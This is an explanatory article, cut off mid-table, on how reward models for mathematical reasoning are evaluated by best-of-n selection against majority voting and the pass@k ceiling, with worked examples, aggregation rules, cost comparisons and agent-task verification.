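# Testing reward models by best-of-n selection and greedy search, and what the pass@k ceiling hides

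## What it means to grade a reward model by letting it choose

A reward model is trained to read a problem and a proposed solution and return a score, which is higher when the solution looks more likely to be right. Researchers in mathematical reasoning often call it a verifier. The solutions come from a different language model, the policy model. Developers use the scores as the training signal in reinforcement learning, to filter machine-written training data, and to pick one answer when the policy model has produced several. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these uses. Picking answers is also a common way to grade the reward model. A tester gives it a handful of solutions to each of a few hundred problems, lets it choose one per problem, and counts the correct choices.

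A simple program can check a final answer against an answer key, but most questions that people want answered don't have one. The tester therefore takes problems that do have a key, lets the reward model choose an answer without access to it, and then uses the key to grade the choice.

### One problem, eight samples

In an invented problem, a teacher buys 5 packs of 12 pencils and gives 2 pencils to each of 23 pupils. How many pencils remain? The correct answer is 60 − 46 = 14. A solution that subtracts only one pencil per pupil gives 60 − 23 = 37.

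An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step based on the problem and the steps so far. On the solution that ends in 37, a good PRM would score "5 × 12 = 60" high and "23 pupils take 23 pencils" low, while a good ORM would give the solution a low score without showing which step is wrong. Before a PRM can choose between whole solutions, the tester has to combine its step scores into one number. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) multiply them in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, whereas Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) take the lowest in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*.

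The reward model needs different solutions to choose from, and sampling provides them. A policy model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Before each draw, the sampler adjusts the distribution using a setting called temperature, T. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that at the critical point in the pencil problem the policy model puts 0.6 on subtracting 23 and 0.4 on subtracting 46. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same, and at T = 0.7 they become roughly 0.64 and 0.36. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so it would answer 37 every time. With the temperature above zero, some of the samples will give 14.

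The reward model chooses one solution from a candidate pool of eight samples. Here is an example pool, with scores from two invented ORMs, A and B.

| Sample | Final answer | Correct? | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | no | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 14 | yes | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 37 | no | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 24 | no | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 14 | yes | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 37 | no | 0.71 | 0.88 |
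| 7 | 37 | no | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 14 | yes | 0.41 | 0.86 |

An automatic checker fills in the "Correct?" column by extracting each final answer and comparing it with the reference. It does not check the rest of the solution.

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single sampled solution has the correct final answer. Here it is 3/8, or 0.375, which is also the average score of a reward model that chooses at random. Maj@8 uses no reward model and takes the most common final answer among the eight. That answer is 37, with four votes to three for the correct answer, 14, so maj@8 is 0. Best-of-8 keeps the solution that the reward model scores highest. Reward model A picks sample 5, which is correct, and scores 1, while B picks sample 1, which is wrong, and scores 0. Pass@8 is 1 with either reward model because at least one of the eight solutions is correct. (When a tester has drawn more than k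 samples, pass@k is calculated with a short formula.) The percentages in published tables are averages of these numbers over all the problems in a benchmark.

Best-of-8 depends only on which solution the reward model scores highest. A ranked sample 8, a correct solution, below all four solutions with the answer 37, but still got the problem right because its top-ranked solution was correct. B got the problem wrong because it scored a wrong solution 0.05 above the best correct one. The choice mattered only because the pool was mixed, meaning it had at least one correct and one incorrect final answer. If all eight samples had been right, or all eight wrong, A and B would have tied.

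In this pool the majority vote fails and A succeeds. People build verifiers for cases like this, where the policy model keeps repeating the same mistake and something has to overrule the majority. But suppose the five wrong samples had scattered, with two at 37 and the others at 24, 10 and 26. Then 14 would win the vote with only three of the eight samples, and a reward model that scored one of the 37s highest, as B does, would miss a problem that voting solves. This is why majority voting is a serious competitor. When Zhang and colleagues tested their first three PRMs on seven benchmarks, majority voting averaged 66.2% and the PRMs averaged 64.9%, 65.5% and 64.4%.

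### Why people test reward models this way

The simplest reason to grade a reward model by letting it choose is that people use reward models to choose among solutions. A tester could instead show it solutions in isolation and count how often it distinguishes good ones from bad, but Liu and colleagues warn that this accuracy may not match performance in use. They recommend testing a reward model intended for best-of-n selection on that task, or at least on a reliable proxy for it.

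The other reason is that best-of-n selection doesn't need step labels, which take a lot of human work or computation to produce. For ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests how well PRMs judge individual steps, human experts marked the earliest wrong step in 3,400 cases. Machlne labelling also takes a lot of computation, at least for training data. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if the policy model samples eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution, to see how many reach the right answer, it must generate 80 more solutions. They estimate that collecting step labels this way and training on them took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. A best-of-8 test on 500 problems needs 4,000 sampled solutions and 500 reference answers, which come with the benchmark.

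Grading by final answer also allows ORMs and PRMs to be compared directly, since both can rank whole solutions. But the checker gives full credit to false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. That may be tolerable when testing an ORM, but it is more of a problem for a PRM, which is meant to judge the steps.

### From a hundred samples to eight

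A 2020 project used a learned scorer to rank samples for collaborative storytelling, but later work on reward models builds on OpenAI's 2021 version for mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and kept about 1,000 for testing. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at a temperature of 0.7 and returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer at temperature 0.

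Cobbe and colleagues used the verifier as a means of solving more problems. Their paper also contains an early form of pass@k called test@N, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in N guesses. They used it to check the variety of the policy model's samples and decide how long to train the model. Test@100 peaked within the first few passes over the training data and then fell because the samples became too alike, so they stopped after two passes. Nobody was yet reporting test@N alongside verifiers' scores as the score to aim for.

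Two years later, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used best-of-n to compare reward models in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had a PRM, trained on human judgements of individual steps, and an ORM each choose among the same solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the ORM for 72.4%, figures that Liu and colleagues reproduce in their survey. The difference is 29 problems (391 against 362), and measuring it took as many as 930,000 sampled solutions.

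As the procedure spread, papers used fewer samples. By 2025, papers on PRMs commonly reported best-of-8 alongside pass@8, which they labeled "upper bound". Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used this format in January 2025. She, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it in *R-PRM* in March and added greedy search, in which the reward model picks the next step rather than a finished solution. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) followed with *SCAN* in September. All three papers tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM that Zhang's team had released, so its scores can be compared across them. The averages are macro-averages, which weight each benchmark equally regardless of its size.

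| Test | Policy model | Benchmarks | maj@8 | Best-of-8 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
| She and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 61.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 4 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 75.7 |

The format was still in use in 2026. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a best-of-8 table for each of several policy models, again with pass@8 as the "upper bound". Some papers now test more widely. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) covers six policy models, averages over five pool sizes from 8 to 128, and compares the results against pass@1.

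### What readers take from the scores

A reader of such a table would naturally conclude that the reward model with the higher score verifies better. She et al. report a best-of-8 score of 49.6 for their own PRM and 48.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They call their result state of the art based on that 1.6-point margin and a 2.6-point margin in greedy search.

The "upper bound" label also suggests that the gap between a score and pass@8 is how much a better reward model could still gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, that gap is 7.1 points in the first row above, 13.4 in the second and 5.6 in the third.

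Researchers also hope that a result will hold with another policy model, a harder benchmark, a larger pool of candidates or a different search method. She et al. expect their PRM to do well in more elaborate search methods that they had not tried. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* has more evidence for its conclusion that its method's benefit is not confined to one family of policy models, since it used six policy models from three families.

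The three rows above give some reason for caution, because the same reward model beats the vote by 1.4 points in two of them and only ties it in the other, the test by She and colleagues. The difference seems to come from two small benchmarks rather than from the change of policy model. In that test, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat the vote on all four of the larger benchmarks, but it got one fewer problem right on AIME 2024 (5 of 30, against 6) and one fewer on AMC 2023 (22 of 40, against 23). In the macro-average, those two problems cancelled its gains on the other four benchmarks.

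## Running a best-of-n test: drawing, scoring and selecting candidates

### Choosing the policy model

A best-of-n test starts with the choice of policy model, which can determine whether a reward model beats the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose among solutions from a 7B and a 72B policy model of the same family. The PRM scored 67.6% against the vote's 66.2% with the 7B policy model, but 69.9% against 70.2% with the 72B one. They suggest that a 7B PRM has trouble supervising a 72B policy model.

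The scores on the seven benchmarks, all with the 72B policy model, point to something narrower.

| Benchmark | maj@8 | Best-of-8 with the 7B PRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.0 | 96.8 | +0.8 |
| MATH | 88.6 | 89.6 | +1.0 |
| Minerva Math | 47.8 | 46.7 | −1.1 |
| GaoKao 2023 En | 73.8 | 77.7 | +3.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.1 | 51.4 | +1.3 |
| College Math | 50.2 | 50.4 | +0.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 84.9 | 76.4 | −8.5 |

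The PRM beat the vote on five of the seven benchmarks, but its average was lower because of MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics. Without that benchmark, its average would have been about a point higher than the vote's. Moving from the 7B to the 72B policy model raised the vote's score on MMLU STEM by 11.1 points but the PRM's by only 1.9. So the larger policy model exposed a weakness in the PRM, but mostly on one kind of question.

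Changing the policy model can also change how the reward models rank. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained six PRMs from the same 7B base model, each by a different method. They tested the PRMs with three policy models on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The table shows best-of-8 results for three of the six PRMs, trained by SCAN (Ding and colleagues), ImplicitPRM (Yuan and colleagues) and LCA (Jia, Fang and colleagues).

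| Selection | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample (pass@1) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 65.8 |
| Majority vote | 18.2 | 56.6 | 67.8 |
| SCAN | 26.4 | 59.8 | 67.4 |
| ImplicitPRM | 19.0 | 59.4 | 70.4 |
| LCA | 25.0 | 59.4 | 69.0 |

SCAN scored highest of the six PRMs with Mistral and Llama, but fell behind the vote with Qwen. It solved 41 more problems than the vote with Mistral and two fewer with Qwen. ImplicitPRM ranked fifth with Mistral but first with Qwen. A tester who used only one of these policy models would have recommended SCAN if it was Mistral or Llama, and ImplicitPRM if it was Qwen.

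In 2024, Yuan and colleagues compared six variants of their own PRM at n = 4. The variant trained with the KTO objective ranked last when Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B generated the candidates, but first when Llama-3.1-70B did.

A reward model intended for one particular system is best tested with that system's policy model. A general claim needs tests with several policy models, from different families and of different strengths. It also helps to know how closely the reward model and the policy model are related. Zhang and colleagues built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the same model that generated the candidates in their main test, so those solutions were about as familiar to the PRM as they could be.

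### Choosing the problems

A benchmark is useful here only if it produces enough pools that mix correct and incorrect answers. GSM8K no longer does. With the 7B policy model in the test by Zhang and colleagues, the majority vote scored 96.7% on GSM8K and pass@8 was 98.1%, so a reward model could add at most 1.4 points. The twelve reward models they compared scored between 95.4% and 97.9%. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the same twelve ranged from 38.2% to 49.9%, with the vote at 44.4% and pass@8 at 59.6%.

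By late 2026 the strongest models solve nearly all of GSM8K, MATH and recent AIME papers at the first attempt, so these benchmarks can hardly distinguish reward models when one of those models is the policy model. A weak policy model still produces plenty of pools with both correct and incorrect answers on the harder benchmarks, and researchers still use them with weak models. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, tested on MATH, AIME and three other sets with a policy model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Whether results from a weak policy model carry over to a stronger one is a separate question, for the reasons above.

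The tester should also check that the reward model was not trained on the test problems. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) removed from their verifier's training data every problem whose wording closely matched one in their test sets. They also removed problems whose ten sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because a verifier can't learn to tell good solutions from bad ones from such problems.

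### Drawing and checking one pool for everybody

Temperature affects how many pools are mixed, with both right and wrong solutions. Suppose that at the critical point in a problem the policy model puts 0.9 on a wrong approach and 0.1 on the right one, and makes no other mistakes. At T = 1, eight samples form a mixed pool 57% of the time. This drops to 29% at T = 0.7 and to 9% at T = 0.5, where nearly every pool consists of eight copies of the same mistake. If the temperature is too high, however, the policy model starts to make mistakes that it would not make in normal use. Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.5. Jia and colleagues sampled their Qwen solutions at 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits the sampler to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

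They also cut solutions off at 1,024 tokens. A solution that reaches this limit usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. Montgomery and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens for a policy model that generates long reasoning before answering.

The number of candidates, n, depends mostly on the compute budget. On a single H100 GPU, Montgomery's team took an average of 448 seconds to generate eight solutions to an AIME 2025 problem with a 32B reasoning model, and 5,514 seconds to generate 128. Generating eight is practical and allows comparison with other papers.

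The answer checker marks each final answer as correct or incorrect, and also determines which answers count as the same in the majority vote. For example, "0.5" and "1/2" should count as two votes for one answer. A plain text comparison would treat them as different, so testers use programs that compare expressions symbolically, such as Math-Verify or SymPy.

Mistakes in grouping equivalent answers hurt voting but don't affect best-of-n, which never groups answers. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems, for a selection rule that combines votes with a verifier's scores. When SymPy grouped the answers, the rule selected a correct answer on 32.1% of problems. This fell to 30.1% with a substitute that matched SymPy's results 89.4% of the time, and to 24.6% with random grouping. They used SymPy to check correctness throughout, so only the grouping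 changed. A checker that groups answers poorly can therefore make a reward model appear better than voting only because the votes were miscounted.

The tester saves the completed pool, with the text, final answer and correctness of every sample, and gives the same pool to every reward model. Maj@n and pass@n should also come from this pool. If each reward model got fresh samples, some would get easier pools by chance, which would distort the comparison. Later tests can also reuse saved pools. Jia and colleagues took their Mistral and Llama solutions from the earlier test by Yuan and colleagues, so they had to sample only the Qwen ones.

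Reward models scoring the same pool of candidates may need differently formatted text. Most PRMs expect a marker between steps, and a PRM that gets the wrong one may score badly just because of the formatting. Jia's team put a blank line after each step for all their PRMs except ImplicitPRM, which computes its scores from the probabilities of the tokens in the solution, so extra characters would have changed them. When the policy model produces long reasoning, a bigger choice is whether to score that reasoning too. Montgomery and colleagues deleted the policy model's thinking and scored only the solution written after it, whereas Kim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B all of the thinking. These are quite different tasks for a verifier, so a report of the test should state which was used.

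### Turning step scores into one score

A tester can combine a PRM's step scores into a single score by multiplying them, taking the lowest, or keeping only the last. The right choice depends on what the PRM learned to predict.

Some PRMs are trained on labels from people or a language model judge that mark each step as right or wrong. Such a PRM estimates the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole solution is correct. Taking the minimum is a rougher version of the same idea, which scores a solution by its weakest step.

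Other PRMs learn from labels produced by Monte Carlo estimation, which samples continuations from each step. Such a PRM estimates, at each step, the chance that the solution will eventually succeed, so the last step's score already takes the earlier steps into account. Multiplying the scores would count the same doubt repeatedly, and taking the minimum would penalize a solution for an early low score even if later steps resolved the difficulty.

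Four invented solutions show the difference.

| Solution | What the PRM predicts | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | step is correct | 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Q | step is correct | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| R | eventual success | 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| S | eventual success | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

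Between P and Q, the last-step rule picks P, which probably has a wrong second step, while the product and the minimum pick Q. Between R and S, the last-step rule correctly picks R, which took a hard route on which most continuations fail but is now nearly certain to be correct. The product and the minimum pick S.

The product of the step scores also favours short solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 each give 0.54, while five steps at 0.90 each give 0.59, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps is more doubtful. The minimum doesn't have this problem, but it uses only the lowest step score.

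Zhang and colleagues tried all three rules on their seven benchmarks. These are the average best-of-8 scores for five of the PRMs.

| PRM | Training labels | 7B policy: last / product / minimum | 72B policy: last / product / minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
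| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 / 64.9 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 69.3 / 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and a language-model judge, where they agree | 66.1 / 67.6 / 67.1 | 69.5 / 69.9 / 69.7 |

The last two rows fit the theory, because the product and the minimum both beat the last step. The first row also fits, but only with the 7B policy model. In the second and third rows, the last-step rule does worse, even though it should do better with Monte Carlo labels.

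MMLU STEM again accounts for part of this. In the first row with the 7B policy model, the last-step rule beats the product on every other benchmark. With the 72B policy model, it still beats the product on five of the seven benchmarks but has a lower average because it is 4.8 points behind on MMLU STEM. Without that benchmark, the last-step rule would also beat the product for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B with the 7B policy model, though not for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B. The last-step rule is a sensible default for a PRM trained on eventual success, but it needs checking on problems outside the test.

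How the tester combines a reward model's scores matters as much as many of the differences that papers report between reward models. It changes the result for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B by 1.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats the majority vote's 66.2% by 1.4 points when the tester multiplies its scores, but falls just short, at 66.1%, when the tester keeps only the last score.

When a test compares PRMs of different kinds, each should get the rule for combining step scores that suits it. Jia and colleagues multiplied the scores of PRMs that output probabilities and took the minimum for those that output other kinds of numbers. Multiplication doesn't work for scores that can be negative, since two bad steps at −2 and −3 would give a product of +6. The tester has to fix the rule before seeing the results, because trying three rules on the test problems and reporting only the best result gives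 a reward model three chances, while a competitor with a fixed rule gets one.

The minimum and the product both assume that one wrong step ruins a solution, but a reasoning model may make a mistake and then fix it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, whose method was new in September 2026, handles this with a PRM that predicts the probability that each step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If a solution is certainly valid until a step with a break probability of 0.9, its chance of being valid drops to 0.1. If the next step has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.8, that chance rises to 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.82. Taking the minimum would therefore score this solution 0.1, while taking the last value would score it 0.82.

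### Selecting a winner and breaking ties

The tester selects the candidate with the highest score, unless there is a tie. Ties are rare when a reward model outputs a number with many decimals, but common when the verifier is a general language model asked for a score out of five.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of attempts at computer tasks. With whole-number scores, 26.7% of the comparisons ended in a tie. Averaging 16 rounds of scoring cut this to 5.5%. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, eliminated the ties. For example, if the model puts 0.6 on a 4 and 0.4 on a 5, the attempt gets 4.4 and beats another at 4.1, though a whole-number judge would have given both a 4.

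It did not remove the errors, as one of their examples shows. Two attempts at speeding up a slow database query both produced a faster query, but only one had checked the result against the original. In 100 rounds of marking out of five, the correct attempt won 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have given it about 56 wins. It won 69 rounds and lost 31 when marks on the same scale were averaged, and won 77 on a 20-point scale. Compared with the 56 wins expected from coin tosses, the finer scores did add information, though less than the disappearance of 88 ties might suggest.

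The fairest way to handle a tie for the top score is to count the fraction of tied candidates that are correct. If three candidates tie and two are correct, the problem counts as 2/3. This equals the average result of picking one at random, without the noise. Taking the first candidate in the list can inflate the verifier's measured accuracy. If several policy models contributed to the pool and the strongest model's candidates always come first, this rule breaks ties in that model's favor.

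### Estimating best-of-n from a larger pool

Sometimes the tester has more samples than the test needs, say 64 scored solutions per problem for a best-of-8 test. Averaging the results over every possible group of eight is better than using only the first eight, which would waste the other 56. A short formula computes this average without listing the groups.

Let N be the number of scored samples and n the group size. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, so that there are C(N, n) possible groups. Now rank the samples from the lowest score, i = 1, to the highest, i = N. The sample at rank i wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are i − 1 samples below it, so it wins C(i − 1, n − 1) groups. Its chance of winning a randomly chosen group is therefore

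C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

The best-of-n estimate for the problem is the sum of these chances over the correct samples.

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. Ranked from lowest to highest, the four samples win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the second and fourth samples are correct, the best-of-2 estimate is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, or about 0.67.

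The pencil problem from earlier works the same way. For best-of-4, there are 70 groups, and the weights of the eight ranks are 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 10, 20 and 35, all divided by 70. ORM A has correct samples at ranks 2, 7 and 8, so its estimate is 55/70, or 0.79. ORM B has them at ranks 2, 3 and 6, which gives 10/70, or 0.14.

Two checks will catch most programming mistakes. With n = 1, every sample has weight 1/N, so the result must equal pass@1. With n = N, the top-ranked sample has all the weight. Tied samples each get the average weight of the ranks they occupy.

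The estimate has no systematic error, because any n of the N samples are equivalent to a fresh draw of n. It also varies less between runs than an estimate from a single group. A pool of 64 samples contains more than four billion groups of eight, but these overlap heavily, so they provide far less information than that many separate tests would.

The formula works only if a candidate's score doesn't depend on which others are in the group. That excludes majority voting, any rule that adds votes to scores, and the verifier of Kim and colleagues, which processes all the candidates together before scoring any of them. In these cases the tester can draw random groups and average the results. Montgomery and colleagues did this for all of their selection rules, drawing 1,000 groups per problem from pools of 64 or 128 samples. Their 95% intervals on AIME 2025 are about half a point either way. The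 test has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so intervals this narrow can only reflect the redrawing of groups, not how the result would change with other problems.

### Combining votes with scores

A deployed system can combine voting with scoring. The simplest way is to add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and pick the answer with the highest total.

In the pencil problem, where 14 is correct and 37 is a common mistake, ORM A gives the three solutions ending in 14 a total of 0.88 + 0.93 + 0.41 = 2.22. The four ending in 37 get 0.62 + 0.55 + 0.71 + 0.48 = 2.36, so the weighted vote picks 37. Plain best-of-8 with the same scores picks 14.

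A second rule, pessimistic verification, takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the answer gets more votes. Montgomery's team used a penalty of 0.5 × ln(N) / (votes + 1). With N = 8 samples, the penalty is 0.26 for an answer with three votes and 0.21 for one with four. The answer 14 gets 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and 37 gets 0.59 − 0.21 = 0.38, so the rule selects 14, the correct answer.

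Montgomery and colleagues compared the rules using 32 candidates per problem, drawn from a 32B reasoning model and scored by a 1.5B verifier. LiveBench Math contains mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample (pass@1) | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
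| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The verifier did worse than the vote on the three mathematics sets when used alone, but adding it to the vote improved the vote's results on all four sets. Yuan and colleagues had found something similar in 2024, when two versions of their PRM did not beat the majority vote on their own but did when combined with it.

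Kim and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which chose worse on all five of their benchmarks when they weighted its scores by votes. The most likely explanation is the quality of the votes. Montgomery's test used a fairly strong policy model, and voting alone worked well. Kim's team used a much weaker one, and plain voting did worse than every other method they tried. In one of their examples, a small verifier gave its highest score to the only correct solution among 16 candidates, but the weighted vote chose a different answer because the correct one had a single vote.

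Plain best-of-n is a better measure of a reward model than a weighted vote, which can score well even when the reward model is useless. A reward model that gave every solution a score of 0.5 would turn the weighted vote into an ordinary majority vote. In Montgomery's test on AIME 2025, it would have scored 66.6%, well above the real verifier's best-of-32 score. A tester who cares about the final system can also report the weighted-vote score, next to the majority-vote score to show what the reward model added.

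### Counting the cost of the verifier

Reward models differ widely in how much computation they use. Many process a solution once and output a score. Others, such as R-PRM (She et al.), generate an analysis first. R-PRM generates ten analyses of every step by default, so scoring eight candidates of ten steps each takes 800 analyses per problem. An ordinary PRM processes each of the eight solutions once.

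Montgomery and colleagues compared the computation and time used by their 1.5B verifier, which reads each solution once, and Heimdall, a 32B verifier that writes a long analysis. Checking 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem with the small verifier took 2% of the computation used to generate them. One round with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than generating the solutions. The small verifier took 1.66 seconds, and two rounds of Heimdall took 3,424 seconds. Some of this gap comes from model size rather than the written analysis, since Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters.

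The time spent on a slow verifier could go into generating more candidates. Generating eight solutions and checking each twice with Heimdall takes about 1,441 seconds per problem, while generating 32 and checking them with the small verifier takes about 1,436. A table that lists both verifiers under "best-of-8" leaves out the 24 extra candidates that the small one could have had in the same time. On AIME 2025, the small verifier combined with votes did better at every time budget below 22.5 minutes per problem. Above that, extra candidates helped less and less, and the written analyses could do better. A test with a fixed n therefore won't show when a slow verifier is worth the extra time.

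Even a verifier that generates no text can add substantially to processor time. When Yuan and colleagues timed best-of-n on MATH-500, adding an ordinary 8B reward model roughly doubled the total processor time with a 7B policy model and increased it by 11% with a 70B one. The reward model's share of the total was much larger than in Montgomery's test because the policy models wrote short solutions and Yuan's team ran the reward models on slower software than the policy models.

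A fair report gives the verifier's computation or running time beside its score. If the verifier averages several analyses, the report should also give the result with a single analysis. The most informative comparison fixes the total compute budget but not how each method uses it, and includes a majority vote that uses the whole budget for extra samples.

### Choosing among agents' task records

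By 2026 researchers were also applying best-of-n to agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and reading the results. For agents, a candidate is the whole record of one attempt, and an automatic test of the outcome replaces the answer key. Majority voting usually can't serve as a baseline, because two attempts at a programming task almost never end in identical code, so the verifier has to beat pass@1 instead.

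Kwok and colleagues ran such tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, without training it for this task. They asked it three separate questions: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed signs of failure. On a sample of attempts, the verifier ranked a successful one above a failed one 75.2% to 76.4% of the time with a single question, and 78.3% of the time with all three.

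It compared attempts in pairs, which introduces another bias because a language model may favour whichever attempt comes first in the prompt. To cancel this, it arranged the candidates in a random ring and compared each with its two neighbours, so that every candidate came first once and second once. It then compared each leader from this round with every other candidate. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

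GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench V2. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of the tasks. The attempts that the verifier chose succeeded on 86.5%, a gain of three tasks over a single attempt. That gain is still notable because the verifier was an older and weaker model than GPT-5.5, and a 7B PRM had trouble with a 72B policy model.

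The gain was similar on MedAgentBench, where agents look up and handle patient records in a simulated hospital system. With five attempts per task from Claude Opus 4.8, the result rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

Their test on SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues, used a different kind of pool, made up of one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, and the verifier's choices scored 78.2%. Always choosing Claude Opus 4.5's attempt would have scored 76.8%, so the verifier gained 1.4 points, or seven issues, over that baseline. The right baseline for a mixed pool is the best single model's score, because a verifier could reach it just by recognising which model had written the code.

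## Computing the pass@k ceiling and reading the gap beneath it

A best-of-8 score of 49.6% could mean that the reward model chooses badly from good pools, or that the pools are poor even though it chooses well. To find out which, a tester needs pass@1 and pass@k from the same pools. Pass@1 is the average score of a random pick, and pass@k is the score of a selector that picks a correct solution whenever the pool contains one.

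### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one correct sample, but the result can vary a lot between runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew 200 samples for each programming problem and used them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Suppose that c of the n samples are correct. Of the C(n, k) possible groups of k samples, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong ones. The share of groups with at least one correct sample is therefore

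pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group of k includes a correct one and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all its problems.

With 16 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 8, 3,003 of the 12,870 possible groups of eight contain only wrong samples. The pass@8 estimate is therefore 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.767. As a check, a group fails only if both correct samples are among the eight left out, which has probability 8/16 × 7/15 = 0.233. Software should also multiply fractions like these instead of computing the binomial coefficients, which can be very large. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits.

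Chen and colleagues showed that treating c/n as the chance of success and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Here it gives 1 − (14/16)^8 = 0.656. This calculation amounts to drawing the eight samples with replacement, so the same wrong sample can be drawn more than once.

If the policy model's true chance of success is 1/8, its true pass@8 is 0.656, the same value the shortcut gave. But a policy model with that chance gets 2 correct samples out of 16 only 29% of the time, and the table also shows the other outcomes.

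| Correct samples out of 16 | How often | Estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
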